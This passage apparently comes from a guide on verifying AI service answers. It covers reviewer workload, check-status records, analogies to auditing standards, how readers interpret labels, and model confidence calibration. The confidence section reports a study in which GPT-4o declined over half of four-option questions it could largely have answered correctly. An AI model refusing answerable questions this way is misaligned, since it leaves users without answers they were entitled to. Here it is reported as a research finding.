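(expected loss without review − expected loss after review) ÷ minutes of review.

An answer that is almost certainly wrong is a low priority for checking, because the service loses little by withholding it. A doubtful answer that the reviewer has no way to check is also a low priority.

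### Why reviewers miss errors

In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article that the Kansas Press Association republished, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh calls the effort of checking AI output a "verification burden". Writers usually know when they have finished, but people checking a text don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or when they can stop looking. Finding an error creates more work, since someone has to correct the text and check it again. Finding nothing feels unproductive, and people may become less vigilant when the automation is usually right. Feigh compares this with airport security, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones.

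The burden depends on who does the checking. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (2026), Trattner describes how the newspaper VG uses AI to suggest headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions first. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that used the system. A journalist then checks each suggestion, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

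At another newspaper, Bergens Tidende, AI writes short versions of finished stories. An editor estimates that the story's reporter can check one in a few seconds to a couple of minutes, while writing one by hand takes three to five minutes. About one in ten needs a fix. Nobody timed this work, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper helps fund the research centre he directs. But such quick checks are plausible, because the reporter already knows what a correct summary would contain. A service should likewise send a doubtful answer to someone who knows the case. If that cut a review from 10 minutes to 2, one person could complete 240 a day.

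People tend to check less carefully when they have more to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests for approval make people less careful until they approve by reflex. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026), Tate and Yang add that expert reviewers may resign, and that their junior replacements may trust AI more and sign off faster. A reviewer's confidence is also an unreliable sign that the work is sound. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that would have revealed the particular fault.

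A service can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by including answers with known errors among those they review. If that share falls late in the day or after a busy week, the real capacity is lower than 48 reviews.

### What a reviewer should receive

An AI assistant can pass its mistakes on to reviewers, even though it may save them time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people who judged AI outputs alone with people who had help from one of two AI assistants. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Help Nearly Halved Their Ability to Catch Its Mistakes* that researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute ran the study with 416 people.

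Overall accuracy hardly changed, with groups of raters getting 62.5% of the questions right without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with it. But accuracy fell on the questions the AI model had got wrong, which are the ones people need to do well on if their job is to catch its errors. It went from 36.7% to 20.6% with one assistant and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the other. The first assistant offered several ranked answers. When its top answer was wrong but a lower one was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one task and 16% on another. The study compared separate conditions and doesn't establish that the assistants caused the lower accuracy.

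*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on what helps. Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easier to check than the task would be to do alone, and otherwise they can increase it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. An escalation should therefore contain:

- the customer's question and the exact claim in doubt
- the reason for the escalation, such as a failed calculation or two conflicting passages
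- the relevant passages with the text around them, and a link to the full source
- a list of any evidence that the automated checks didn't read
- the deadline, and the harm that an error or a delay would cause

The reviewer has to see the answer, but the automated checker's verdict and any suggested correction can stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded an opinion. The form should also let the reviewer correct the answer, make it less specific or decline to decide, because a reviewer who is unsure has to guess if the only options are "approve" and "reject".

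### When the queue is full

If 280 answers a day enter a queue and one reviewer clears 48, the queue grows by 232 a day. After five days it contains 1,160 answers, or about 24 days of work for the reviewer, so the service has to limit which answers enter the queue.

The limit can change with demand. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns when to pass questions to experts with limited capacity. Each new case delays others, so the effect of passing on another question depends on how busy the experts are. When reviewers are idle, the service can escalate any answer for which a review saves more than it costs. When they are busy, a new case should join the queue only if it would save more than the least valuable case already waiting. If that case would save $12 and the new one $9, and both take 10 minutes, the service should handle the new one without a reviewer.

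If an answer can't enter the review queue, the service can release it if it scores above 0.83, offer a vaguer version if that version is reliable enough, or otherwise withhold it. If a case reaches its deadline without a review, the software should treat it like any other check that times out, and never as approved.

A customer whose answer is waiting for review should get a realistic estimate of the wait or a referral to another source. If the review queue fills up every day, the service needs more reviewers, a better quick check or fewer kinds of question.

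## Recording and reporting what was not checked

An answer that reaches a customer may have passed the strong check, passed only the weaker one, or gone out after the strong check timed out. The text looks the same in each case, and the customer could not tell which happened from an added tick or confidence score.

Suppose the service in the running example sends the 280 middle-score answers to the strong check as usual, but 14 of the checks time out, and in 20 others the software can supply only part of the source document.

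| At the strong check | Answers | What the service learns |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and passed | 180 | The answer is right |
| Checked and failed | 66 | The answer is wrong |
| Checked without result | 14 | Nothing new, and about 27% of such answers are wrong |
| Checked on partial evidence | 20 | Whether the part it read supports the answer |
| Not checked | 720 | Nothing beyond the cheap check's score |

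If the service released the 700 high-scoring answers and the 180 that passed the strong check, and put a tick on each, about four-fifths of the ticked answers would not have been through the strong check.

Similarly, a single confidence number doesn't show how much checking it already reflects, which someone deciding whether to check further needs to know. In this service, an unchecked answer is right 90% of the time, and so is an answer that the cheap check has scored at 0.90, so both would be labelled "90%". Running the cheap check on the unchecked answer costs $0.002 and will change the figure to 99% in 70% of cases, to about 73% in 28% and to 10% in 2%. Repeating the check on the answer it has already scored will probably change little.

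### The check status

A check status is a record, attached to an output or claim, that names a specific check. Calling the 720 answers above "not checked" would be too vague, because they did go through the cheap check. The example below returns to the tenant who asks whether a lease allows dogs.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The tenant of Flat 12 may keep a dog |
| Check | Strong check: a judge model compares the claim with the lease, run by the service that wrote the answer |
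| Evidence read, out of evidence supplied | 14,000 of 19,000 tokens; lease signed 3 March 2025; Schedule C ("Exempt buildings") unread |
| Result | Supported by the part it read (clause 14) |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 10:42; took 48 seconds |
| Reason for any skip | Schedule C is a scanned image, and the software could not extract its text |
| Estimated error rate and its basis | 12% (interval 8% to 17%); 24 errors in 200 audited answers with a partly read source, November 2026 |

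The software should fill in the token counts, the time and the reason for the skip, since it has these facts and the judge may not. The result field holds one of the verdicts for incomplete evidence from an earlier section. The error rate comes from a random audit of similar cases. It describes that group and not this particular lease, so the entry has to name the group. If the service has never audited such cases, the error rate field should read "unknown".

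The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is the Malaysian edition of an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. It gives auditors a test for whether a record is complete, which is that an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the job should be able to understand from the file what the team did, when and how extensively, what it found, and which important judgements it made. If evidence conflicts with the final conclusion on a significant matter, the team must record how it dealt with the conflict.

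The standard also forbids deleting anything from the finished file before its retention period ends. Anyone who amends the file must record the reason, the date and who made the change. When an AI service reruns a check, it should likewise add a new entry and keep the old one. Otherwise it could run a check five times, fail four times, and keep a record of only the pass.

### How uncertainty adds up

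A report usually depends on several claims. If claim *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ and errors are independent, then

Pr(every claim is right) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

If a report contains ten unchecked claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 95%, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely to be right. Even with ten answers from the running example's high group, each 99% likely to be right, the report would contain an error about one time in ten.

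Errors in claims that share a source are not independent. If all ten claims come from the same price list, an outdated list can make them all wrong. The table compares three cases in which each claim is 95% likely to be right. In the middle row, the shared source has a 3% chance of being out of date, which would make every claim wrong, and each claim also has about a 2% chance of a separate error.

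| How the errors are related | Chance that all ten claims are right | Chance that at least five are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | about 1 in 16,000 |
| One shared source, plus separate errors | 79% | about 3% |
| All ten right or wrong together | 95% | 5% |

The average number of wrong claims is 0.5 in every row. When claims share a source, both a perfect report and one with many wrong claims become more likely. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the chance that all ten claims are right could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The lower figure applies if no two errors ever occur in the same report.

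In the middle case, confirming that the source is current only raises the chance of a perfect report from 79% to 81%, but removes nearly all of the risk that half the report is wrong. A service can find such sources if the evidence field gives the exact document and version for each claim.

Some claims also matter more than others. Suppose the report's conclusion depends on only three of the ten. With no strong checks, the chance that all three are right is about 86%. Running the strong check on those three shows whether they are right and costs 60 cents, compared with $2 for all ten. The report can then list the claims that support the conclusion and any others that remain unchecked.

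### Keeping the status in later summaries

These calculations are possible only if each claim's status stays with it. If a property manager has a model condense the tenant's file and the summary reads "Dogs allowed (confirmed)", the next reader can't tell that Schedule C was missing. An earlier section described an agent that accepted a false conclusion from a summary of its own work, and a person reading a colleague's summary can make the same mistake.

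The safest method is to give each claim an identifier and have ordinary code copy its status, so that the summarising model never rewrites the status. A sentence that combines several claims should carry the weakest status among them. If one claim passed the strong check and another was not checked, for example, the sentence should be marked as unchecked, because an average of the two statuses would hide the unchecked claim.

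A check that the summary matches the report needs its own entry. The summary can accurately repeat an unchecked claim, so passing this check doesn't make the claim more likely to be right. The identifiers also help when several reports repeat the same unchecked claim. Readers might mistake the reports for separate sources that agree, but the shared identifier leads back to a single entry.

### How financial auditors report missing evidence

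Financial auditors also have to report on more than they can examine. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* accepts that an audit can't reduce the risk of error to zero, partly because it has to finish within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Auditors therefore put the most effort where they expect the most errors. But they may not skip a procedure that has no alternative just because it is difficult, slow or expensive.

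Auditing standards distinguish two levels of assurance. *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025), from the IAASB, the board that writes the international standards, explains them in plain language.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical job | An audit of financial statements | A review of financial statements |
| Amount of work | More extensive | Less extensive |
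| Confidence obtained | High, but not absolute | Substantially lower, but still useful |
| Form of the conclusion | An opinion that the information meets the criteria | Whether anything found suggests that it doesn't |

The last row is the most useful for AI checking. An auditor who has done less work uses a different form of conclusion, rather than giving the same opinion with a lower percentage attached. The assurance standard requires the auditor to explain in the report that the work was less extensive and the assurance substantially lower. The auditor can also give separate conclusions in one report, at different levels of assurance, for different parts of its subject.

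An AI service could use the same forms. For an answer that passed the strong check, it could write "We compared this answer with the full lease, and the lease supports it." For one of the 700 answers released after only the cheap check, it could write "We found no sign of an error in a quick check, which is much less thorough than our full check."

Auditors have separate rules for missing evidence. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, in the edition issued by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, sets out four cases, which depend partly on whether errors are material and pervasive. An error is material if it is large or important enough to matter to users of the accounts. Its effects are pervasive if they spread beyond specific items, affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures fundamental to understanding them.

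| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor's qualified opinion approves the accounts "except for" a named matter. The exception covers the "effects" of an error the auditor found, or the "possible effects" of a matter for which evidence was missing. If evidence was missing, the report must also explain why, for example because records were destroyed or the auditor was appointed too late to watch the stock count. The standard does not allow softer phrases such as "subject to" because they are not clear or forceful enough.

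In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. The auditor can't say in the report that they audited the accounts, only that the company engaged them to do so. They normally can't include the usual section on key audit matters, because discussing other parts of the work might make the accounts seem more credible than they should. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish regulator's latest revision, keeps these rules for financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

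Because the software did not read Schedule C of the lease, the service should give the equivalent of a qualified opinion and say that the lease allows dogs, except for the possible effects of Schedule C. If the software reads only the cover page, the service should give no verdict. It also shouldn't display ticks for the address, date and signature, because they would make the missing verdict easy to overlook.

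An auditor doesn't have to qualify an opinion because one procedure was impossible if another procedure supplied the evidence. In the same way, if the strong check times out but a person reads the whole lease, the claim has a full check. In extremely rare cases, an auditor can also disclaim an opinion when the evidence on each uncertainty is sufficient but their combined effect is too hard to judge. The combined effect of many doubtful claims in a report can also be too hard to judge.

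The comparison with auditing has limits. Auditors assess risk largely by professional judgement, whereas an AI service with thousands of similar answers can measure its error rate. "Audit risk" means only the risk of approving accounts that are materially wrong, but a service also has to count the right answers it rejects. An auditor also has to be independent of the company, while an AI service often checks its own work, so the example record shows who ran the check.

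### How readers interpret unmarked claims

An accurate record can still mislead readers if it leaves unchecked items unmarked. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when fact-checkers put warnings on only some false headlines. They expected people to assume that a headline without a warning had passed a check.

In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines on a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate). Some of the participants saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines, while a comparison group saw no labels. The comparison group gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. Participants who saw labels gave the labelled headlines a lower average, 0.187, but gave the unlabelled false headlines a slightly higher one, 0.229.

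The second experiment used a large red "FALSE" stamp and had 1,568 participants. One group saw the stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and a "TRUE" stamp on three-quarters of the true headlines. The table shows the share of headlines that people would consider sharing.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
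| False, stamped | not applicable | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | not applicable | not applicable | 46.0% |

When the only stamps were "FALSE", people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect. Although the "FALSE"-only group was told that an unstamped headline might be either unchecked or true, 38.3% still thought unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0% of the group that saw both stamps.

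Pennycook and colleagues show with a mathematical model that some extra trust in unmarked items is reasonable. If the running example's service released every answer but marked the 75 that fail the strong check, 25 of the other 925 (2.7%) would be wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. But if the service checked only 10 answers at random and marked the one error it could expect to find, 9.9% of the unmarked answers would be wrong. A customer who doesn't know how many answers the service checked can't tell these two situations apart.

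At the rates found in the second experiment, warnings reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if about a third or more of those headlines carry a warning. The participants were online workers making hypothetical choices about political news, so this threshold may not apply to AI answers. The remedy is still easy to copy, because a service that marks answers that failed a check can also mark the ones that passed.

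However, marking both also made people less willing to share true headlines with no stamp. In the running example, a bare "not checked" could discourage customers from using 693 correct answers a day. A more useful label would include the measured error rate: "Not individually checked. About 1 in 100 answers like this is wrong."

### How readers interpret "unsure"

A fact-check that reaches no verdict may still change what people believe. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023; published in the journal PNAS in 2024). Some participants saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check under each headline, some saw one written by people, and some saw none.

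| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, although they identified 18 of the 20 false ones. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT's fact-check of a false headline was inconclusive, belief in the headline rose by 9 points (interval 2 to 16), and willingness to share it rose by about 10. When a ChatGPT fact-check wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief fell by almost 13 points.

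The size of the effect for "unsure" is doubtful, because the result rests on two headlines and the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. The wording may have contributed to the effect, since ChatGPT's unsure replies often contained phrases such as "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support. The table also suggests that the "unsure" verdict was informative, because 13 of the 15 headlines that got it were true. A reader who knew that would have been right to believe them more. A service should therefore audit its undecided cases and publish how often they turn out to be right, since readers will otherwise guess.

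According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna acknowledges that the version of ChatGPT in the study is outdated and that other models may give different results. In contrast, Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a smaller, four-week experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which 67 people were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot helped them.

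None of these experiments compared a word such as "probably" with a figure such as "73%". A service can make this comparison itself. It can show customers answers whose accuracy it knows, express the doubt in different ways, and ask how likely each answer is to be right. If customers who see "probably" estimate 90% for answers that are right 73% of the time, the service should use the figure or find a different word.

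### Whether a model's stated confidence can fill the gap

The easiest way to fill in the error-rate field would be to ask the model how confident it is. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, all now well behind the best models. Each model answered 1,000 four-option factual questions.

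The researchers measured confidence in two ways. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, and they showed the model its own answer and had it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The phrases were worse than the adjusted probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The probabilities also needed adjustment. GPT-4o's were far too extreme, so the researchers divided the underlying scores by 4.1 to make the probabilities match the model's accuracy. This adjustment requires questions with known answers and access to the model's probabilities, which a service may not have.

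When the models could decline to answer, both measures helped predict whether they would. To test whether confidence caused this, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity along a direction associated with confidence. Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, falling from 59.2% to 53.7%. So a model's confidence can determine whether it answers, even if it is not a good guide to whether the answer is right.

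GPT-4o's own abstentions were not very selective either. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it declined 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%. It would have got roughly 60% of the declined questions right if it had answered them. It may have abstained too often because the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

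Giving the model a numerical threshold didn't solve the problem. When its adjusted confidence is 80%, GPT-4o should answer at any threshold below 80%, but the researchers estimate that it would still abstain half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Most thresholds had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded the prompt. So telling a model to "answer only if you are at least 80% sure" doesn't guarantee 80% accuracy, or even that the model will apply the threshold.

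Newer models may state their confidence more accurately, but a service can find out only by comparing that confidence with audited results. If a model describes its answers as "almost certain" and an audit of 200 such answers finds 30 errors, the record should give an error rate of 15%, with an interval of about 11% to 21%, and name the audit as its basis. The model's phrase can still help sort answers into groups. If the model abstains, the record should give that as the reason the answer is missing, not as the result of a check.

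### Which warnings to show

People may stop reading reports of what was not checked if there are too many of them. On a normal day, the service in the running example releases 905 answers, 700 of them without a strong check. If it put a warning on each of the 700, 693 of the warnings would be on right answers. Customers would soon learn to ignore the warnings, including those on the seven wrong answers. Reviewers who get too many approval requests similarly stop looking carefully.

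The headline experiments give some support to this objection. The small "Disputed" label lowered the average accuracy rating by only about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, and Pennycook and colleagues suggest that many participants may not have noticed or understood it. The red stamp, which came with an explanation, had a much larger effect, but that experiment measured sharing, not belief.

The service can keep a full record for every answer and show a warning only when it would change what the reader does. Suppose acting on a wrong answer costs the customer *L*, and confirming the answer first costs *K* and always catches an error. Confirming is then worthwhile when

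error rate > *K* ÷ *L*.

If a wrong answer costs $5 and a phone call to confirm it costs $1, the threshold for a warning is 20%. High-group answers have an error rate of 1%, so they don't need one. A typical middle-group answer whose strong check timed out has an error rate of about 27%, so it needs a warning if the service releases it. If the answer is about a drug dose and an error costs $500, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and even high-group answers need a warning. Whether an answer needs a warning therefore depends on how it will be used as well as on its check status, and a service that doesn't know the use should assume that an error would be expensive.

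A useful warning also identifies what is missing and what the reader can do about it. "AI can make mistakes" gives the tenant nothing to act on. A better warning would give the tenant a check that takes a minute: "Clause 14 allows dogs, but we could not read Schedule C, which lists exempt buildings. Check it before you get a dog."

Showing fewer warnings brings back the implied truth effect, because readers may assume that every answer without one has passed a full check. A general notice at the top of the page helps only partly, as did the instructions in the second headline experiment. The service can add a small "fully checked" mark to the 205 answers that passed the strong check, so that readers can see that the other 700 have not. The mark doesn't interrupt anyone, and the service can keep prominent warnings for the cases that need action.

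The full record can go behind a link, but the warning must be visible without a click. In one version of DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, people had to click a button to see each of the 40 fact-checks. About half opened most of them, 37 on average, and the rest opened only seven or eight. A program that uses the answer in a later step should receive the whole record every time, because repetition won't make it skip fields.
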